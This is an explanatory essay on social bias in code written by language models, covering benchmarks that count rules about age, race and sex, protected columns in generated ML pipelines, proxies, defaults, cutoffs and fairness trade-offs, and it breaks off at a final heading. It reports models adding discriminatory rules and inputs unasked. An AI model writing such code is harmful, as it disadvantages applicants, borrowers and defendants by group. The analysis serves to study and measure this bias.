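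Models that avoid race in a rule can still have racial associations, which evidently come out in parts of the program where the models are less careful. Du and colleagues also asked models to write test cases, which are invented people for checking that a function works. When the function assessed the risk of HIV, the models frequently made the high-risk patient a Black man. Nine of the eleven models, including GPT-4o, were less fair in test cases than in functions.

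Age and employment status also differ from race in that many legitimate rules mention them. Pensions, driving licences and insurance prices depend on age, and unemployment benefit depends on not having a job. A model trained on documents and code full of such rules has many examples to follow when writing another. Age is also a number, and programs often compare numbers with limits, whereas a rule about race has to name a group. This would explain why age persists in almost every experiment, but nobody has tested it directly, for example by giving a model ages as named bands and races as numerical codes.

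Models do not reliably leave race out. In a variant of the COMPAS experiment, Chen and colleagues first asked GPT-4o which attributes it would need to assess the risk of reoffending, and only then showed it the attributes in the dataset. The share of functions biased on race rose from 7% to 80%. The same two-step prompt raised the share biased on race only from 0% to 4% on the census data, and cut the share biased on sex from 21% to 1% on the credit data. Chen and colleagues do not explain the jump to 80%, which comes from one model and one batch of 100 functions. Still, it shows that finding no bias with one prompt does not guarantee finding none with another, even with the same model and data.

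### How much of the figure comes from the prompt

All five benchmarks show the model the protected attributes. Liu and colleagues name one in the function's header, and the other four benchmarks include them in a list. None of the experiments measures how often a model adds a rule about age when given a prompt that doesn't mention it, such as a one-line request to shortlist applicants.

This limits what the figures mean, but the experiments are a fair imitation of a common situation. A personnel database usually holds a date of birth and often a person's sex, and developers commonly show a model the columns their program will read. The experiments are much weaker evidence about code that a model writes from a one-sentence request that lists no columns.

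The wording around the list also matters. With the German credit data, Chen and colleagues compared a prompt that told GPT-4o to use every attribute with one that told it to choose:

| Attribute | Must use all | May choose |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 62% | 21% |
| Age | 85% | 94% |
| Type of job | 90% | 15% |
| Housing | 83% | 3% |

In this experiment, forcing the model to use every listed attribute tripled the bias on sex. Bias on age was slightly higher when the model could choose, perhaps because the remaining attributes carry more weight once it drops the others. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to use every attribute on the list unless the prompt stressed that it didn't have to. A developer who pastes in a list of columns without comment may therefore get code similar to the forced version.

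Even trivial changes in a prompt's wording affect how often the generated code is biased. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the same tasks in five wordings that meant nearly the same thing. The share of functions biased on gender varied from 26% to 45%, and the share biased on age from 22% to 33%. The share biased on race stayed below 2% for all five wordings.

The surrounding software can matter more than the phrasing. Rabbi and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5-turbo on their 343 tasks as the lone developer in a framework for simulated software teams. Its bias on race was 0.91% in that set-up, compared with 19.42% in the main experiment, and its overall CBS was 36% instead of 61%. In Chen and colleagues' census task, GPT-4o's bias on marital status fell from 93% to 22% when it could search the web, but its bias on age stayed at around 100%.

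Rules about age appear despite all this variation, but a figure such as 60.58% describes only one model with one kind of prompt. A company that wants to know its own rate would have to measure it with its own prompts.

### Temperature and model size

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero the model always chooses the most likely token, while higher settings let it choose less likely ones more often. If models wrote explicit rules only because they occasionally chose unlikely tokens, the rules should disappear at low temperatures.

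Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate these rules. At that setting, Huang and colleagues found a rule about age in 29% of GPT-3.5-turbo's functions and a rule about gender in 12.5%. At 1.0, the setting for their main experiment, both figures were 23%. Rabbi and colleagues tested the same model on different tasks and also found that rules about age became less common, and rules about gender more common, as the temperature rose. GPT-3.5-turbo's most likely version of a function therefore often included a rule about age, while rules about gender depended more on chance.

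Other models responded differently when Rabbi and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2. CodeLlama's CBS more than doubled, from 28.5% to 65.19%, while CodeChat-bison's halved, from 40.06% to 19.36%. CodeLlama was the least biased of the four models at 1.0 and the second most biased at 0.2, so a ranking of models by CBS means little unless it states the temperature.

Some of these figures also look unreliable. At a temperature of 0.4, CodeChat-bison has a CBS of 21.81% overall but 27.02% on age alone, which is impossible if every program biased on age also counts towards the total. The large differences between settings are probably real, but the small ones aren't worth interpreting.

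Sun and colleagues report that higher temperatures reduced bias in standard models but made their code worse, and made little difference to models that reason before answering. Liu and colleagues had found something similar in CodeGen, whose CBS was highest at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.5 and declined above 0.6. The experiments found no setting that developers can rely on to remove explicit rules.

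The evidence that larger models write more biased code is weaker than it first appears. Liu and colleagues found that the CBS of CodeGen rose from 9% with 350 million parameters to 45% with 2.7 billion and 63% with 6.1 billion, and they concluded that larger models have learned more social bias. But they counted a program as acceptable if it contained meaningless text or merely repeated a word from the prompt, for instance by checking whether a person's ethnicity equals "sick". Small models presumably write more programs like this, so part of the increase may only show that larger models are better at writing working code.

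The same problem affects Huang and colleagues' comparison. CodeChat-bison had the fewest biased functions, but it completed only 33% of the tasks, against roughly 60% for the GPT models. Functions that fail at a task such as assessing employability have less opportunity to show bias.

Model size makes little difference where models from one family can be compared on equal terms. On Du and colleagues' fairness score for functions, where higher is better, Llama 2 scored 0.83 with 7 billion parameters and 0.84 with 13 billion, while CodeLlama scored 0.78 and 0.74 at the same sizes. The gap between Llama 2 and CodeLlama is larger than the gap between the two sizes of either model. CodeLlama is Llama 2 with extra training on code, which may have weakened some of the original model's tendency to avoid unfair judgments.

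### Which models researchers have tested

The models tested in these papers can be older than the publication dates suggest. Rabbi and colleagues published in 2026, but the newest of their four models is a version of Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024. They kept GPT-3.5-turbo for their later experiments so that the results would be comparable with earlier work. This is sensible, but it means that the 60.58% figure describes a model that was several generations old when the paper appeared. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, and a version of Gemini that they do not specify.

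In the most recent experiment, presented in October 2026, Sun and colleagues gave FairCoder's tasks to open models, the largest of which was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. When the models wrote code without reasoning first, the average bias rate was 64%. This is far higher than Du and colleagues' figures for models of similar size, although both teams used the same benchmark and detection tool. The difference must come from the choice of models, the prompts or the counting method, and is another reason to distrust any single number. Small open models are also a poor guide to the much larger commercial systems that write most professional code.

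Researchers who study résumé screening have tested newer models. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tests 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for demographic bias in how they judge anonymised résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports a trend towards smaller racial gaps, which is some reason to expect newer models to write fewer rules about race into code. That audit's race and gender comparisons do not cover age, so they give no reason to expect fewer rules about age, which GPT-4o used in nearly every income function it wrote.

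Outside researchers ran all of these tests on finished models. The companies that build models could run the same benchmarks before release and publish the results in their system cards, the reports that describe a new model's abilities and risks. The benchmarks are cheap enough for this, since Rabbi and colleagues estimate that all their experiments, with well over 100,000 model calls, cost about $889.

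## Protected attributes as inputs to a trained model

Many programs that judge people contain no hand-written scoring rules. They contain a machine learning pipeline, which derives its rules from past cases. Here is an invented pipeline for the shortlisting job, in which the sex column holds 0 for men and 1 for women:

```python
features = ["years", "degree", "career_gap", "sex"]
predictor = LogisticRegression()
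predictor.fit(past[features], past["hired"])
new["score"] = predictor.predict_proba(new[features])[:, 1]
```

The first line lists the input columns. The second selects logistic regression, a method that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The third finds the weights that best reproduce past hiring decisions, and the fourth scores the new applicants. The trained predictor is a small statistical model, separate from the language model that wrote the code.

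Anyone reading the hand-written program could find the five points for having no career gap, but this file contains no weights. Training computes them from the table of past applicants, so another employer could run the same four lines on its own records and get different weights. If managers used to reject women whose records matched those of the men they hired, training gives sex a negative weight, and every woman who applies gets a lower score than a man with the same record. If the managers treated men and women alike, the weight ends up close to zero. The code is the same in both cases, so someone checking it for prejudice will find only the word "sex" in a list.

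### How often language models include the column

Bui and colleagues tested ten language models on seven datasets. The tasks were to predict reoffending, income, employee performance, insurance charges, creditworthiness, success in the bar exam, and the rate of violent crime in a community. Each dataset had two or three sensitive attributes, usually race, sex and age, along with up to 11 ordinary ones. The researchers wrote 50 versions of the request for each dataset, 350 in all, with help from GPT-5.1. In every request, they listed the attributes in random order and told the language model that it could use any of them but should use only the useful ones. They asked for either conditional statements (if-rules like those in the earlier benchmarks) or a particular kind of predictor, such as logistic regression or a random forest.

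On average, a given sensitive attribute appeared in 87.7% of the pipelines and 59.2% of the conditional programs, according to the paper's abstract. The body of the paper gives 88.3% and 58.7%, which fit the results for the individual language models better:

| Language model | Pipelines | Conditional rules |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 98.6% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 96.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 94.3% | 64.4% |
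| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 92.8% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 91.9% | 73.0% |
| Phi-4 | 89.3% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.3% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.7% | 43.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.2% | 63.6% |

These figures are averages over attributes, so the share of pipelines that use at least one sensitive attribute must be at least as high. Pipelines had the higher figure in 178 of the 200 combinations of language model, dataset and attribute.

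The result is most striking for race, which language models leave out of explicit rules more often than any other attribute. On the income task, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B used race in conditional programs at a rate that Bui and colleagues could not distinguish from zero, but it included race in 94% of its pipelines. Whatever training discourages a language model from writing a rule about race evidently has much less effect when race is one name in a list of columns.

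### What the language models leave out

The language models did not simply copy every column they saw. Bui and colleagues tested for this by adding three useless attributes to each dataset: an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number. Llama 3.3 70B kept 89.1% of the sensitive attributes but only 11.0% of the useless ones. The other models also dropped useless columns selectively, and the models did the same in conditional programs.

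This control rules out indiscriminate copying, but it doesn't establish that including sensitive attributes is "a deliberate choice", as Bui and colleagues call it. The request said to use only useful attributes. Race probably helps to predict income in census data and a favourite colour doesn't, so a language model that keeps race and drops the colour is following the most obvious reading of the instruction. Bui and colleagues compare the sensitive attributes only with useless ones. A comparison with ordinary predictors, such as a defendant's prior convictions, would be more informative. It would show whether language models are somewhat cautious about race, keeping it less often than prior convictions, or treat it like any other column, keeping both equally often.

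In the crime dataset, they also varied the number of non-sensitive attributes listed alongside the sensitive ones, from 5 to 90. With 5, Llama 3.3 70B used sensitive attributes in 90% of its conditional programs, and with 90 this fell to 20%. The share of its pipelines that used sensitive attributes only fell from 95% to 93%.

Bui and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of program to differences in how language models conceptualize them, but these figures suggest a simpler explanation. Someone who writes an if-rule has to choose a threshold and a consequence for each attribute, so most rules use only a handful, and race is less likely to be included as the list of available attributes grows. Adding a column to a pipeline takes only one word. When Llama had only five ordinary attributes to choose from, its gap almost disappeared. Company databases often have dozens of columns,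 and with that many, testing only if-rules would be most misleading about what the same language model does in a pipeline.

The complexity of the task made less difference. In the easy version, the language model only had to load the data and choose columns. In the complex version, it also had to split the data, tune the predictor and report several measures of accuracy. For this comparison, Bui and colleagues told the language models not to use sensitive attributes, because without that instruction the rates were too uniformly high to compare. The average rate across nine language models was about 63% for the easy version and 70% for the complex one, compared with 47% for conditional rules under the same instruction. The direction of the change varied by model, with CodeGemma 7B rising from 64% to 95% and Gemma 3 27B falling from 64% to 52%.

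Larger language models were not reliably better. In the Qwen2.5 family, which ranges from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the smallest used sensitive attributes most often, but the one with 14 billion used them least. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the rate for pipelines only from 98.6% to 94.5% in CodeGemma and from 89.1% to 83.8% in Llama. (The paper's table gives these figures under the heading for conditional rules, but the values at zero match the main results for pipelines, so the headings must be swapped.)

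### The argument for leaving the column out

Bui and colleagues count these columns as bias because using them violates fairness through unawareness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines this as the principle that an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes to make decisions.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) discusses a closely related principle under its legal name, anti-classification. A program satisfies anti-classification if it passes the counterfactual test for every possible pair of records. A predictor that takes sex as an input but gives it a weight of exactly zero violates the first principle, because sex is among its inputs, but satisfies anti-classification, because changing a person's sex doesn't change the prediction.

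The case against including the column can be set out in four premises:

1. A protected attribute among the inputs changes some people's results.
2. Changing a person's result because of a protected attribute needs a justification, and better predictions are not enough.
3. If the column were gone, the predictor would no longer disadvantage people on that ground.
4. Nothing else requires the attribute to be an input.

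If all four are true, a pipeline that includes the column discriminates without justification, and the language model should have left the column out. Each is false in some cases, but not all of those cases count in favour of the generated pipelines.

### The weight may be zero, or may correct an error

If an employer's managers treated men and women alike, sex will get a weight close to zero in training, so including the column changes almost nobody's result. A decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, may contain no question about sex.

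That would show that the predictor doesn't discriminate, but it wouldn't be a reason to keep the column. As Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, a protected attribute that adds no predictive power can safely be removed. Removing it also avoids the risk that its weight will change when someone retrains the predictor on newer data.

A weight well above or below zero is harder to interpret. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents.

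Some invented numbers show what happens. Let A be 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else, let U be a driver's aggressiveness, which the insurer can't observe, and suppose that

preference for red = U + A

accident risk = U

For example, two drivers might both have an aggressiveness of 2, but the one with A = 1 has a preference for red of 3, and the one with A = 0 has a preference of 2. A predictor that uses both race (A) and preference for red can learn the formula "preference minus A", which gives the correct risk for both drivers (3 − 1 = 2 and 2 − 0 = 2). A predictor that uses only the preference for red must charge more as it rises, so the first driver pays more, a racial disparity created by leaving race out.

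The fair predictor would nevertheless fail the counterfactual test. If a tester changes the first driver's race and leaves the preference for red at 3, the predicted risk rises from 2 to 3. The predictor does meet Kusner and colleagues' similarly named standard, counterfactual fairness, which compares the driver's prediction with the one they would have received if they had belonged to another race. Their preference for red would then have been 2, and the predicted risk would have stayed at 2.

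Applying Kusner and colleagues' standard requires knowing what causes what. They stipulate the causes in the red-car example, but a real insurer has to argue for its assumptions. A hiring predictor trained on the choices of prejudiced managers would also have a substantial weight on sex, and that weight would reproduce the prejudice. Telling whether a weight corrects an unfairness or repeats one requires knowing how the past outcomes came about, and neither the code nor the weight contains that information.

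### Other columns can stand in for the missing one

The best-known objection to unawareness is that removing a column doesn't remove the information in it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this redundant encoding and gives the example of a Facebook profile. Deleting the fields for a gay man's sex and the sex he is interested in almost certainly wouldn't hide that he is gay, because an earlier study had found that the preferences of a man's male friends were enough to predict his own.

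In the shortlisting pipeline, suppose past managers marked women down and women more often have career gaps. If the developer deletes "sex" and retrains, the model shifts part of that weight to career gaps, because a gap is now the best available clue that an applicant is a woman. Women without a gap do better than before. Women with a gap may still be at a disadvantage, and men with a gap are too, although the managers never marked those men down.

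The remaining columns determine how much of the original disadvantage survives. Three columns about experience and education reveal only a little about an applicant's sex. Dwork and colleagues are concerned with advertisers who hold months or years of a person's online activity. A predictor could probably recover almost everything from those records.

This objection shows that removing the column is not enough to make a predictor fair, but it doesn't show that the column should stay. Deleting the sex column at least weakens the managers' penalty, which a predictor trained on their prejudiced decisions would otherwise reproduce in full. A stricter principle would remove the stand-ins as well, but Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that anyone can define them satisfactorily. Nearly every useful input correlates to some degree with a protected attribute, and some that correlate strongly, such as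 education in hiring, may still be legitimate.

### When ignoring sex or race is unfair

Corbett-Davies and Goel's main argument is that better predictions can justify using a protected attribute. They examine COMPAS scores, which estimate on a scale of one to ten how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges in parts of the United States consult these scores when deciding whom to release before trial. The scores don't account for sex, but women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories.

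Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, with a risk score of seven, about 55% of the women reoffended, compared with about 65% of the men (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023). Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who detained everyone with a score of seven or more would therefore lock up some women who posed less risk than men who went free. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court accepted the practice because it makes the scores more accurate, but did not rule on whether it violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

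Using sex as an input gives a man who would never reoffend a higher score because of what other men have done. This is a real drawback, and it resembles an employer paying a woman less because other women earn less. But leaving sex out doesn't avoid the problem, because it raises women's scores based on what men have done.

The comparison with salaries shows where the argument from accuracy fails. Reoffending is a defendant's own behaviour, but women's lower pay is partly the result of how employers treat them, so a predictor that accurately reproduces past salaries also reproduces any discrimination in them. Race raises the same problem in criminal justice. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white people who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, particularly for minor drug crimes. If a pipeline uses arrests to measure reoffending and includes race as an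 input, differences in policing can appear in its predictions as differences in behaviour. The case for including sex in a COMPAS-style score therefore does not automatically extend to race, even in the same dataset.

The argument from accuracy is stronger in medicine. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider a rule that recommends a blood test for anyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes. Asian Americans have higher rates of diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a predictor that uses only those two factors underestimates the risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients. With these estimates, the rule recommends tests for white patients whose actual risk is at least about 1%, but for Asian patients only if their risk is at least about 3%. Some Asian patients therefore miss a test they need while some white patients have an unnecessary one,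 which benefits neither group because there are enough tests for everyone.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that if a protected attribute adds information about risk, then under fairly mild mathematical conditions no rule that ignores it can produce the best possible decisions. "Best" means best for a decision-maker who weighs benefits and harms the same way for everyone. The theorem doesn't quantify the loss from ignoring the attribute, and they acknowledge that it can be smaller than people expect. They also note that race-specific medical scores may encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races, and that sex-specific risk scores may reduce trust in the courts. They think ignoring the attribute can be justified despite the loss, but that someone has to compare the harms of using it and ignoring it in each case.

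The premise that accuracy is never enough is therefore too strong. It is most convincing for pipelines trained on people's past judgments, such as hiring decisions, and least convincing when the outcome is a disease that laboratory tests can measure.

### Keeping the attribute without predicting from it

Protected attributes are also needed to check for bias. Researchers could not have found that COMPAS scores overstate women's risk without knowing which defendants were women. An employer that deletes sex from its records can't compare the shares of men and women it shortlists. Bui and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act encourages organisations to collect sensitive data for finding and correcting bias, so language models that write pipelines will encounter these attributes more often.

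But a developer can check a predictor without giving it the attribute. Dwork and colleagues observe that a tester can evaluate fairness using data the classifier never receives. In the shortlisting pipeline, the developer could delete "sex" from the list of features but keep it in the table, then compare men's and women's scores after the fourth line runs.

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* describes methods that use a protected attribute during training, and aim to equalize outcomes between groups, but produce a predictor that scores applicants without it. Bui and colleagues say their count would wrongly label some of these methods as biased. The error is probably small, since none of the 180 pipelines they read used one.

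The need for audits is a good reason to keep a protected attribute column in the database and even in the script, but not to train the model on it.

### From a column to an outcome

Because the justification depends heavily on the task, the 87.7% is best understood as a measure of what language models do by default. The models in this experiment nearly always used race, sex or age to make predictions when the list they were given included them without a warning. They did so for insurance charges, where age clearly affects cost, and for employee performance, where it is hard to explain what age adds. The benchmark counts both as bias. It also counts the use of city and region, and the use of race in the crime dataset, where race is a characteristic of a whole community and not of any individual.

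Bui and colleagues didn't train the predictors or check that the code runs, so the figure doesn't measure the share of pipelines that treat people unequally. For the same reason, the gap between 87.7% and 59.2% doesn't establish that pipelines do more harm than if-rules. A sex column might have no effect on the predictions, whereas an if-rule about sex has an effect written into it. But the column could also do more harm, because a weight on sex shifts every woman's score, while an if-rule may affect only people near the cutoff.

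The missing experiment is to train the pipelines twice, with and without the sensitive columns, and compare who passes and how often the predictor is wrong about each group. Training a predictor for every program would take a lot of computation, but a random sample would answer most of the question. The comparison would distinguish columns that barely matter from those that reproduce past prejudice. It might also show that removing some columns does harm, for example that removing sex from the COMPAS data leaves women worse off. Giving the same requests to human data scientists would also help, because without their results nobody can tell whether language models are more careless with these columns than the people whose code they learned from.

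## Proxies, cutoffs, weights and defaults

Code can contain value judgments about people that nobody requested, even if its rules and input columns leave out protected attributes. The table gives one line of code for each of six common kinds.

| Kind of judgment | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | `if a["postcode"] in high_default: score -= 10` | Applicants lose points for their neighbours' unpaid loans |
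| Cutoff | `if score >= 25:` | A score of 24 is worth no more than a score of 0 |
| Weight | `if a["degree"]: score += 10` | A degree is worth as much as five years' work |
| Default for missing data | `years = a.get("years", 0)` | A blank answer counts as no experience |
| List of categories | `points = {"BA": 10, "MSc": 12}.get(a["award"], 0)` | A qualification missing from the list counts as none |
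| Easily measured objective | `reward = 1 if seconds > 30 else 0` | Listening to a health message stands in for being healthy |

A proxy is a stand-in for a protected attribute, and using one can do harm. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose AI system learns from twenty years of loans that people in one postcode often default. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans there harms people of that origin, even though the data doesn't include race. But the paper also quotes the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who point out that "genuinely relevant" criteria sometimes happen to be reliable proxies.

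A lender can test whether a postcode predicts default only because it reveals race by checking whether it still predicts default among borrowers of the same race. If it does, the postcode carries some other information, perhaps about local wages, and the lender has to decide whether to hold local wages against an individual borrower. A language model that writes code using postcode in response to a one-sentence request has no loan records to run this test on.

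A cutoff is arbitrary when nothing about the decision favours that number over nearby ones. Weights and cutoffs can only be interpreted together. Changing one weight can move people across an unchanged cutoff, but doubling every weight along with the cutoff changes nobody's result.

Defaults are easy to overlook because they affect only incomplete records. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) discusses an earlier study by Fernando and colleagues, who found that groups' rates of good outcomes differed least among people with missing values and concluded that those records were fairer. According to the 2025 paper, this may be misleading, because people with missing values may simply do badly whichever group they belong to. In the shortlisting program, an extreme case, an applicant who leaves experience blank can score at most 15, which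 is too low to pass, so the pass rate is zero for both men and women with blank entries.

A list of categories does harm when it has no category for some of the people it sorts. In the table's example, an applicant with a vocational diploma gets the same zero as one with no qualification. There is more research on gender lists. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Gendered Web Forms*, describe how forms without a non-binary option leave some people to choose a wrong answer or go without a service, which may not be possible if the service is health care. *Beyond the Boolean* (2023), which drew on interviews with programmers and posts on Reddit, found that much of the code posted on Reddit treats gender as strictly binary. Language models learn from public code, so they have many such lists to imitate.

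The 30-second rule comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang et al., 2024) explains that ARMMAN's planning system counts a woman as engaged if she listens to a message for more than 30 seconds. A phone system can record listening time automatically, whereas finding out whether the message improved her health would take a medical study. People chose this measure, but the pressure to use whatever the database already holds is the same when a language model has to pick something to maximize.

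### How often they appear in generated code

Basha and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to count such judgments. They started with 15 types of bias from earlier research and kept the six that a reader can reliably identify from one piece of code. This excluded poor measures and badly chosen objectives. Two of the researchers labelled 784 Python snippets by hand, often giving a snippet several labels, and language models extended the labelling to the full set of 7,840.

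| Type | Meaning of the label | Labelled by hand | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming or documentation | A name or comment attaches a good or bad description to an attribute | 100% | 98.89% |
| Stereotype | The logic associates a trait with a group | 55.99% | 69.95% |
| Demographic | Group membership brings an advantage or disadvantage | 51.91% | 69.97% |
| Representational | The code includes one group in something desirable and omits others | 14.41% | 15.77% |
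| Threshold or cutoff | A rigid limit determines the outcome | 14.41% | 19.07% |
| Proxy | An unprotected input stands in for a protected attribute | 0.64% | 4.57% |

The 100% figure for naming probably reflects the dataset more than the models. Basha and colleagues credit the snippets to Huang and colleagues, but the example they print, `find_superficial_people(people, ethnicity)`, has the same form as Liu and colleagues' leading prompts. The total of 7,840 is also exactly 20 times Liu and colleagues' 392 prompts. If the snippets do come from those prompts, researchers wrote the loaded names and the models only completed the functions. Basha and colleagues acknowledge that the way the dataset was built may have influenced the figure. They still conclude that bias in generated code is mostly in names and descriptions rather than program structure, but this dataset can't support that conclusion.

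The figure for proxies, which comes from only five snippets, is also a poor guide to ordinary code. Basha and colleagues use the proxy label only when a snippet refers to no protected attribute, so they never apply it to a function that takes ethnicity as an input. The higher figure for the full set is no more reliable, because Google's Gemini applied the proxy label to nearly 40 of the hand-labelled snippets and was right once.

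This taxonomy has no separate types for weights or missing data. Bui and colleagues did not look for proxies in the pipelines they studied and left that question to future research. No one seems to have published a count of how often language models penalize career gaps, or treat a blank answer as a zero, without being asked to.

### The career-gap rule in a pool of 200 applicants

To see how much one such line can matter, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply through the shortlisting program. In the table, "enough experience" means five years with a degree or ten years without one, the program's requirement for people with no career gap.

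| Applicants | Men | Women | With the career-gap rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap, enough experience | 56 | 36 | pass | pass |
| Gap, a degree and at least 8 years | 4 | 6 | pass | pass |
| Gap, enough experience, but not both a degree and 8 years | 0 | 12 | fail | pass |
| Not enough experience | 40 | 46 | fail | fail |

With the rule, 60 men and 42 women pass, so the women's pass rate is 0.70 of the men's. Without it, 60 men and 54 women pass, and the ratio is 0.90. The program passes the counterfactual test for sex with or without the rule.

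"Without it" here means that everybody gets the five points, whether or not they have a gap. If a developer tried to correct the weight by deleting the two lines that award the points, the program would become stricter unless the cutoff also dropped from 25 to 20. Nobody without a degree could pass at 25, and graduates would need eight years' experience instead of five.

The program falls below the four-fifths line in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024) only when it includes the career-gap rule. The guideline is a rough check, and it is least sensitive when a program passes nearly everyone. If 95% of men and 80% of women passed, the ratio would be 0.84, which is above four fifths, even though women would be failing four times as often as men.

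### Why no cutoff satisfies every standard of fairness

Pass rates don't measure whether the people who pass can do the job. An employer could also require that good applicants have the same chance of passing in every group, that weak applicants have the same chance in every group, and that shortlisted applicants are equally likely to be good whichever group they belong to. These requirements usually conflict, even though each sounds reasonable.

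Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A would do the job well, and 20 of 100 in group B. These shares are called base rates. The table compares group A with two possible shortlists for group B.

| | Group A | Group B, same precision | Group B, same error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good applicants who pass | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Weak applicants who pass | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
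| Share of the shortlist who are good (precision) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

In the middle column, the shortlist is equally reliable for both groups, but a weak applicant from group A is four times as likely to get through as one from group B. In the last column, weak applicants have the same chance in both groups, but half the people from group B on the shortlist can't do the job. An employer who noticed would have a reason to distrust everyone from group B, including the 16 good applicants. Equal pass rates would make this worse, because 50 people from group B would have to pass and at most 20 of them could be good.

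No cleverer cutoff can avoid the conflict, because the quantities are tied together by arithmetic. If p is the base rate, then

share of weak applicants who pass = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × share of good applicants who pass

If two groups have the same precision and the same share of good applicants passing, but different values of p, the left-hand side must differ between them unless precision is perfect, which makes it zero for both.

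This formula comes from Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, summarizes the result as saying that false positive rates and precision can't both be equal across groups when base rates differ. That summary omits the condition that the same share of good applicants passes in each group. Without that condition, an employer could equalize both by passing 80% of the good applicants in group B and only 20% of those in group A, though few people would call that fair.

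Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, about 70% turn out to have the predicted property.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property get the same average score in each group.
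- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have it also get the same average score in each group.

A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to methods that don't use a person's group as an input.

Kleinberg and colleagues explain the argument over the COMPAS risk scores as a conflict between two standards of fairness. Critics showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to get a high score, while defenders showed that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. Somebody has to decide which standard matters more, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend either.

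The theorem rules out meeting every standard at once, but that doesn't excuse a bad rule, because many programs could do better on all of them. If the 12 women who fail because of a career gap would do the job as well as the people who pass, the rule rejects good applicants and the employer gains nothing.

### Equal treatment or similar outcomes

The choice between standards is part of an older dispute between individual and group fairness. Rozado, writing for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, describes individual fairness as treating people the same regardless of their group, and group fairness as an approach that may treat them differently to make group outcomes more equal. The dispute now involves the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency behind the four-fifths guideline. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, defended the withdrawal of agency guidelines in June 2026, arguing that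 every individual is entitled to equal treatment (HR Dive, 2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the agency's decades-old guidelines on hiring practices has since gone to the White House for review.

The case for equal treatment is that people apply for jobs as individuals. A man with a career gap loses the same five points as a woman with one, and it doesn't help him that most men have no gap. An employer could also raise the ratio to 1.00 in an objectionable way, by adding points for being a woman until 60 women pass. Some men would then score lower than women with identical records.

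Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the same agency, defends scrutiny of group outcomes. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. On this view, a low ratio is a reason to examine a rule but doesn't require equalizing the results. Removing a rule that has nothing to do with the job widens opportunity without treating anyone differently because of their sex.

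If the career-gap rule doesn't predict performance, both sides can support dropping it, because doing so is consistent with equal treatment and brings the outcomes closer together. Without the rule, six more men than women pass, because more of the men have the required five years of experience. Someone committed to equal treatment would accept that difference, but someone who wants similar outcomes would ask whether five years is really necessary, given that many of the women may have spent some of those years raising children. The answer depends partly on evidence about the job and partly on how much an employer ought to do about disadvantages it did not cause.

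Even an employer that cares only about equal treatment can use figures on group outcomes. Rozado asked 20 language models to choose between pairs of people for benefits such as promotions and loans, swapping the gender labels so that men and women had equally good records overall. The models chose women 56.4% of the time. Removing the gender field reduced this only to 54.1%, probably because the first names still revealed gender. Rozado recommends both hiding gender and ethnicity from the models and monitoring group outcomes, which can reveal unequal treatment that remains after a field is hidden.

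### Weights that language models choose

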